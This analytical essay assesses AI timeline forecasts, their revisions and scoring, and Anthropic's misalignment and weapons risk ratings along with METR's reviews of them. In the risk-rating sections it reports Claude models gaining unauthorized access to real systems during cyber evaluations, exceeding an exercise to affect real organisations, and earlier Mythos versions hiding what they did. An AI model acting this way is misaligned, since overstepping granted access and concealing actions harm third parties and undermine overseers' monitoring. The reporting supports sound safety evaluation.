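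The estimates also vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

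Narayanan and Kapoor don't think reciprocal scoring solves the problem. New evidence may not change people's views on extinction much, so extra effort may not bring them closer to the truth. Forecasters can also now use the tournament's published medians to guess what others will say.

They also argue that you can't tell from track records who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and G, who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better log score.

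That number is so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, roughly 140,000 would be enough. If the grader used only questions to which F gave less than 1%, about 1,400 would be enough. A forecasting platform could collect that many questions about ordinary unlikely events. This weakens the argument about track records, but it doesn't answer the one about aliens, because skill at those questions might not carry over to AI catastrophe.

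Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules inflate estimates too. The log score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will score better by choosing the higher end of her range. But under a proper rule, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average. If she thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally plausible, her honest probability is their average, about 0.5%, which is half the top of her range and about fifty times the bottom.

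A government also can't avoid judging the risk. If the evidence can't support an estimate of 10%, it can't support "negligible" either, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is low enough. How much the disagreement matters depends on the policy. A safeguard worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.1% would be justified by any estimate in the middle half of the experts' answers. If a policy is worth adopting only when the risk is above 5%, some of the experts' estimates are above that threshold and others below, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much harder to answer.

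## How have forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities fared through their revisions?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleague Eli Lifland have the best-documented record of revisions in AI forecasting. They work at the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which each of them gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 50% chance of arriving. They now define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

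| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
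| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of these dates are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's first two come from Metaculus, where he raised his probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 from 30% to 40%. His median moved by about 20 years, but his probability for 2040 rose by only ten points. Similarly, Lifland's median early on moved from 2060 to 2050, while his probability for 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%.

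The dates in the column are also for different events. In November 2020 Kokotajlo was forecasting a "point of no return", in November 2023 when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and in April 2025 an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself. These events may happen close together, but a grader can't treat the dates as repeated forecasts of the same event.

### An old mode and a new median

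When the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, several newspapers correctly reported that its authors had pushed back their predicted date, but measured the change wrongly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains in a note added that November that 2027 was its authors' mode, the single most likely year. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared that mode with the new model's result when every input was set to its median. The model's website used Lifland's inputs by default, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

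A forecast's mode and median can be years apart. Someone who gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029 has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029, and a reader who compares the two will see a two-year delay even though the forecaster hasn't changed her mind. Kokotajlo's median did move by about two and a half years, from 2028 at publication to December 2030. Counting from 2027 instead of his 2028 median adds another year to the apparent delay.

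The title *AI 2027* made it easy to mistake 2027 for the team's median forecast. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, explained at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. The AI Futures Project also concedes that it didn't report its old medians very prominently.

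### The reversal of 2026

From April 2026 the forecasts moved the other way, and the group also changed its headline milestone. Until August it mainly reported dates for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November it switched to a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

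| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster progress on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the second change made sense only if Opus 4.6 was better than Kokotajlo had expected. The median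 forecasts for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that their forecasts hadn't changed much. They had added two more ways to predict the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August, the level needed at 20, and the doubling time at five months. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

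log₂ 19 × 5 = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

and gives May 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, the figure the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the answer would be November 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo said this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement was probably weaker evidence than it looked, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly tried not to look at results while choosing the inputs.

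Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, their August model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November.

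All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028.

### What can a grader conclude from this path?

The November surprise is the closest the record comes to a resolved forecast. If the true speed-up was 1.7 or more, the August model, which gave that outcome a probability below 4%, gets a log score below ln 0.04 = −3.2. A model that gave it 20% would have scored −1.6. But the outcome is itself an estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's figure for the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic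 also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the resolution. And people noticed this question because the answer was surprising, so a fair test would include every quantity the model predicted for November.

A jump this large is consistent with rational forecasting. Suppose news this striking had a 4% chance in August and would raise the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 to 60%. The martingale property then requires an August probability of at least 0.04 × 60% = 2.4%, which is very easily met.

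Outsiders disagree about whether the forecasters updated too late or too far. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people updated too quickly. He notes that METR studied only the speed of AI research, not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains much of the speed-up. In one model he cites, if that power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 24% faster with no extra help from AI. Both critics could be right, because someone can ignore small pieces of evidence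 for months and then overreact to a large one.

The forecasts seem to do worse on Nordhaus's test, because revisions often repeat the direction of the one before, but this is weak evidence against them. Kokotajlo's recorded revisions all moved his forecast earlier up to 2022, later from February 2025 to January 2026, and earlier again after that. Lifland's first seven revisions, in years, were −10, −12, −3, −3, −1, +2 and +2, so five of the six neighbouring pairs share a direction. If each direction were a coin toss, at least that much agreement would happen about 11% of the time, so the pattern isn't conclusive. Medians also needn't obey the martingale property, so repeated revisions in one direction don't by themselves show that a forecaster updated badly.

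Some of the drift in a median also comes from time passing. If someone thinks AGI has a 21% chance of arriving in each remaining year, her median is always about three years away, and every year without AGI moves it a year later. Kokotajlo's median moved by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026. If his forecast followed this pattern, passing time would account for one of those years and news for the rest.

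Grading old estimates by the newest one, as in a self-resolving market, can't tell us much, because the grade can reverse within a year. In January 2026 Kokotajlo put AGI at the end of 2030, which made his earlier median of 2027 look several years too early. By November the group gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, so 2027 looked good again and the move to 2030 looked like the error. Lifland's view of his own forecast also became outdated quickly. In 2025 he had put a coding milestone at 2030, while the group's first model gave December 2028. In August 2026 he was glad he had chosen the later date, but three months later he expected something more advanced than that milestone in 2027.

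The August forecasts allow some proper grading soon. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to an Automated Coder by January 2027 and 50% by November 2027. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. Kokotajlo's Brier score for November 2027 will be 0.25 whether or not one has arrived by then, while Lifland's will be lower if none has and higher if one has. The two forecasts will therefore get different scores, though on only one event.

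To use those dates, the grader has to know what counts as a slowdown. In August the group announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, though some authors' forecasts had not. The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Three weeks after it appeared, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. Whether six weeks at one company is "substantial" should be settled now, because it will matter a great deal if the milestone arrives in January 2028.

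### How do you grade a scenario?

*AI 2027* made dated predictions but gave no probability for most of them, so a grader can't use the Brier or log score. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead measures how fast each quantity is moving compared with the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall multiplier for 2025 is about 0.65.

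That figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought this gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58–66%.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the seven computing predictions run at 100% and the other eight at 50%. The plain average is 73%. If the other eight fall into three categories and all four categories count equally, computing makes up a quarter of the total instead of nearly half, and the average is 62.5%.

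The choice matters because the authors use the multiplier to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace from April 2025, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 84%, between about May 2027 and July 2028. The authors apparently chose their weights while grading, which would normally be grounds for suspicion, but they preferred the average that made their scenario look less accurate.

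Individual predictions missed in both directions:

| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The grade for the prediction of METR's coding time horizon depends on which version one uses. The graph as first published contained an error. Actual progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph and at 104% of the pace on the corrected one. The original graph is the fairer test of what readers were told, but the corrected one better tests the theory behind the prediction.

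By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they were averaged. Some of the increase probably reflects faster progress, but the group had also changed the sample by dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The benchmark predictions included the clear miss on SWE-bench, while the computing predictions had mostly been on pace, so it isn't obvious whether dropping both sets raised or lowered the estimate. A grader who wants to know whether progress sped up should apply both the old and new lists of predictions to both dates.

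The authors also graded the scenario's descriptions of events, and judged most of those for 2025 to be on pace. They acknowledged a bigger miss for mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects under state direction, as predicted, and the leading American companies were not yet secure against the kinds of attackers the scenario named. Their estimate that China's best models would trail by six months was close to the measured gap of about seven. The descriptions are more open to interpretation than the numbers. For example, the scenario described models as "frequently" retrained, and one reader objected that this could mean every day or every few months. An outside grader would make the verdicts more convincing.

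*AI 2027* describes a scenario that unfolds earlier than its authors' median forecasts, so progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace doesn't refute those forecasts. It would count against someone who had read the scenario as a central forecast.

### What happened to forecasts that resolved?

The best evidence on ordinary probabilities and medians with known outcomes comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. The AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media, to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

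| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
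| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On average, about 77% of the forecasters' ranges contained the answer, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. But the hundreds of ranges covered only seven questions, so they aren't independent tests. The largest miss on a capability question was on Cybench, the measure most directly related to danger. Epoch AI thinks that some forecasters failed to extrapolate the trend and that others expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

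OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the news made respondents more accurate even though they overreacted slightly. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect partly because the two errors cancelled.

Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels did less well. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity level from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. OpenAI made all three changes. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on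 persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI removed the category during the year.

Epoch AI thinks many participants were right to argue that AI was unlikely to invent truly new biological threats. But the risk level also rose if AI could give meaningful help to people with basic training, and participants expected this to happen later than it did. Superforecasters and biology experts made the same mistake in an earlier study, where the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI reached one virology milestone years before experts expected.

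The institute also runs LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who repeatedly answer questions about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd, a member of the panel, had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd found that the experts did better than the superforecasters and the public, but still underestimated the pace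 of progress.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, so his Brier score will be 0.86 if the question resolves "yes".

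His conclusion that almost everyone was too slow is probably right about these measures, but the date of his review exaggerates it. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high, which is the early-closing problem again. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because it graded every question at the same deadline, and its forecasts erred in both directions. Still, if a score passes the forecast level a year early, the forecast was far off regardless of when it is graded.

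Short-term accuracy is also weak evidence of who is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast the research benchmarks about equally well. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39). Some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and predicting every benchmark correctly would not show whether that belief is true.

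### Anthropic's "powerful AI by early 2027"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turned this into a forecast that people could check.

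Redwood listed three things such an AI should be able to do: fully or almost fully automate AI research, do the same for remote scientific work at most companies, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI is obviously incapable of all of these at the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. Anthropic had never attached a probability to the prediction, writing "we expect" in one place and that such systems "could emerge" in another. Redwood assumed Anthropic meant about 50% and gave its own estimate of 6%.

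Redwood also worked out what should happen before July 2027, so that the forecast could be tested sooner. It did this by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | – |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | Engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Tasks that take two weeks |
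| September 2026 | About 5× | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research |

Redwood expected the real December 2026 to look like the March 2026 row. Unlike most forecasters, it also stated clearly in advance how it would update if it was wrong. If the June row came true, it would raise its 6% to about 15%. These estimates are consistent with the martingale property as long as Redwood gave the June row at most a 6/15 = 40% chance.

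The milestones were hard to grade because estimates of the speed-up from AI vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4× for coding in an April 2026 survey, but in August Kokotajlo put the true figure at about 2×. By October, staff were reporting speed-ups as high as 12× in informal polls, more than double what the schedule required for September. Tadepalli doubts such figures. He calculates that even a 7× speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep their best models, their answers implied a speed-up of only 1.3×. That comparison is a little unfair, since they were weighing their best models against an older model, not against working without AI. Still, a grader could mark the September milestone as passed or failed depending on which survey she used.

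As of early December 2026, the prediction is unresolved and looks more likely to fail than succeed. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 at 10%. That is about when AI would be doing virtually all research engineering under the schedule. The November evidence helps Anthropic's case. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, the same as in Redwood's schedule. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, which would be too late for the prediction to succeed.

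Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to have pushed back his date for powerful AI a little. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that it was likely if current trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. In March 2025 he had made a related prediction that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood judged that this had not come true by October 2025, though by June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies. Both cases fit Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect in six months tends to take between six and eighteen.

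If the prediction fails in July 2027, a 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 and Redwood's 6% gets 0.004. The result would favour Redwood's estimate by 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 to 1. If the prediction succeeds, the result would favour Anthropic's by 0.50/0.06, or about 8 to 1. Anthropic would therefore gain much more from a success than it would lose from a failure, provided that it meant 50%.

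Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model complicates the first case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called in September for slower progress. If powerful AI arrives in August 2027, Anthropic could say that it would have met the deadline without the delay. Its 2025 prediction contained no exception for slowdowns, so a grader should count an August arrival as a miss and record the delay beside it.

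## How have AI companies' risk ratings changed, and who checks them?

Unlike its prediction about powerful AI, Anthropic's risk ratings have no date by which they can be checked. Each is a few words long, and the company replaces it some months later. The longest series concerns misalignment and began as a trial exercise. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The most recent rating, for Claude Mythos 5.2, appeared in November 2026 and was reported by the news site Help Net Security.

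| Published | Rating | Models | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | "very low, but not completely negligible" | Claude Opus 4, with some discussion of later models | Misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe |
| 11 February 2026 | "very low but not negligible" | Claude Opus 4.6 | Sabotage |
| February 2026 (first full Risk Report) | "very low but not negligible" | All Anthropic models, mainly Opus 4.6 | Sabotage, including through innocent mistakes |
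| April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Claude Mythos Preview | Misalignment, without honest mistakes |
| 14 August 2026 | "low" | Anthropic's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| November 2026 | "low" | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings |

The first three ratings are almost identical, although Opus 4.6 was clearly more capable than Opus 4. Better safeguards may have offset the extra capability, or the risk may have risen within the "very low" band, as it did in April. By then Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, earlier versions of it hide what they were doing. The company didn't think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

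Each rating also describes the situation on a date before its publication. The pilot relied largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, ten weeks before it was published (Anthropic, 2025), and the August 2026 report describes the situation on 15 July. A rating is a forecast for the coming months only where the company says it will still hold. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic made such a claim in the pilot, arguing that its assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope.

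### Was the August increase hedging?

The Next Web reports that Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". These evaluations test whether a model can break into computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

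The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

None of this was a catastrophe, but it weakened Anthropic's safety argument, which relies in several places on the company not having seen certain kinds of bad behaviour. In a September letter, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The company found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It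 then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The increase could be an honest update, even though it looks like hedging because Anthropic said its arguments "likely still support" the old rating of "very low". In the earlier example, a company's risk is 0.1% if its safety argument is sound and 5% if it is flawed. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw from 2% to 10%, the estimate should rise from about 0.2% to 0.59%, even if nobody can say which step of the argument is wrong. The company could then truthfully say that its argument still supported the old rating but that it trusted the argument less.

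Anthropic would have been hedging if it still believed the risk was "very low" after allowing for possible flaws, but published "low" to avoid embarrassment. The public evidence can't rule this out. However, the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, so there may not have been a single company belief to misreport. Zvi points to a simpler reason for the higher rating. The report rates one component of the risk, deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

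Honest updating seems the likelier explanation, mainly because Anthropic had just learned that it could miss serious incidents for months. If it later returned to "very low" without getting better at detecting such incidents, the August increase would look more like a hedge. By the martingale property, a company that honestly rates a risk "low" shouldn't expect to return to "very low".

The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that the February rating focused on. If Anthropic had known about the incident, the reasoning it used in August might have led it to raise the rating to "low" in February. The February rating may have been fair given the evidence the company had, but the company overestimated how much its monitoring would have caught.

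### A rating corrected backwards

Anthropic later raised its February risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because of a gap in its filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people on those platforms generated around 133 million exchanges without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't screen out even unsophisticated attackers.

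Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from tests of the models. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is reassuring about what happened, but it doesn't show that the original rating was right. If Anthropic should have expected three malicious contractors over those eleven months, there was still a 5% chance (*e*⁻³) that none would appear. The search could also have missed someone who asked for help indirectly.

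A grader can learn more about the earlier rating from this correction than from the misalignment change. When Anthropic published its February report, it hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, though the gap already existed in its own systems. A grader can therefore mark the omission as an error without waiting for an attack or knowing the true probability of one.

One of the four ratings in the February report needed correcting within six months because of a fact about Anthropic's own safeguards. This gives some reason to doubt the other ratings too, and Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Four ratings is a tiny sample, but this is one of the few measured error rates for ratings of this kind.

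### What happens when the threshold moves?

Anthropic also states whether its models have crossed certain capability thresholds. These yes-or-no statements should be easier to grade than ratings, but the company has rewritten the thresholds several times.

The threshold for automated research has changed the most. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research work and one for dramatically accelerating AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the first level, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, a new version of its policy adopted a much higher threshold, based on compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already promised and published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, so it didn't use the change to avoid scrutiny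 of that model. Still, someone who had forecast in January that Anthropic's next models would cross "the AI research threshold" could no longer get a clear answer.

The new wording was itself ambiguous. It could have meant doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the first. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised on 8 July, a model crosses the threshold in either of two ways:

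- It could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress doubles, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

The July revision also clarified that AI doesn't cross the threshold if it only keeps progress at its usual rate, even if progress would be half as fast without it. Anthropic sensibly reasons that constant progress needn't speed up later. But the company made the change one week before the date its August report covers, so a grader can't compare the August answer with earlier ones without knowing whether AI was speeding progress up or only keeping it from slowing.

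The new threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic adopted in May 2026, changed an answer more directly. Previously, it was enough that a model could significantly help threat actors. Now a well-funded team must be able to use the model to design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic said its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. The same evidence might well have met the old one.

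Zvi thinks the new definition is a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to the same harm. He also expects companies to adjust a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. That may sometimes be right, but it means anyone making a forecast about the threshold is partly forecasting how the company will define it.

Economic statisticians deal with similar breaks by publishing the old and new series side by side for a while. AI companies could do the same by giving the answer under both the old and new wordings in the first report after a change. That would let a grader see how much of the change in rating came from the models.

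Redefining the automated-research threshold also affects when outsiders must check the ratings. Anthropic's policy requires outside review in two cases. The first is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, asks for a review. The second is when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and redacts so much that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. Raising the threshold therefore delays the point at which the policy can require outside review without a request from the Trust.

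### Why can't anyone score "very low"?

A scoring rule needs a probability, and people disagree widely about what probability a phrase expresses. In 1951, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent's office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. He wrote in 1964 that he had later asked the colleagues who agreed on that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

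More recently, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people in 24 countries interpret probability phrases from the UN climate panel's reports. The panel defines its phrases numerically, but readers still took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase reduced the problem. If people read Anthropic's ratings the same way, they will take "very low" to mean a higher risk than the company intends.

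Anthropic doesn't use its rating terms consistently either. The table in its February report rates the risk from automated research "very low", but on the next page Anthropic summarizes the risks as "low" for every threat it considers. This makes changes between reports easy to misread. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, says the rating for automated research "stays at 'low'" in August. That matches the February summary, but the rating had risen from the one in the February table.

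Without numbers, a grader also can't test the revisions against the 1/*x* limit, because the published ratings fit both a moderately surprising change and a quite ordinary one. If "very low" means 0.1% and "low" means 1%, the misalignment rating rose tenfold in August, and in February Anthropic should have given such a rise at most a 10% chance. If the terms mean 0.5% and 1%, the rating only doubled, and Anthropic could have given that a chance of up to 50%.

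Even a rough scale would help. Anthropic could say, for example, that "very low" means less than a 0.1% chance of the harm in the next twelve months. Nobody could check one such rating against the outcome, but readers could see how far the rating had moved, and outside evaluators could say whether they agreed with it.

### What has METR found?

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's ratings, and it has usually accepted the rating but criticised the argument for it. In October 2025, both METR and an internal Anthropic team endorsed the pilot's "very low" rating but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

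The reviews of the February reports raise the problem of which version to grade. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report twice, first the version published on 11 February and then a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clearly presented but thought more analysis would improve the report in some places.

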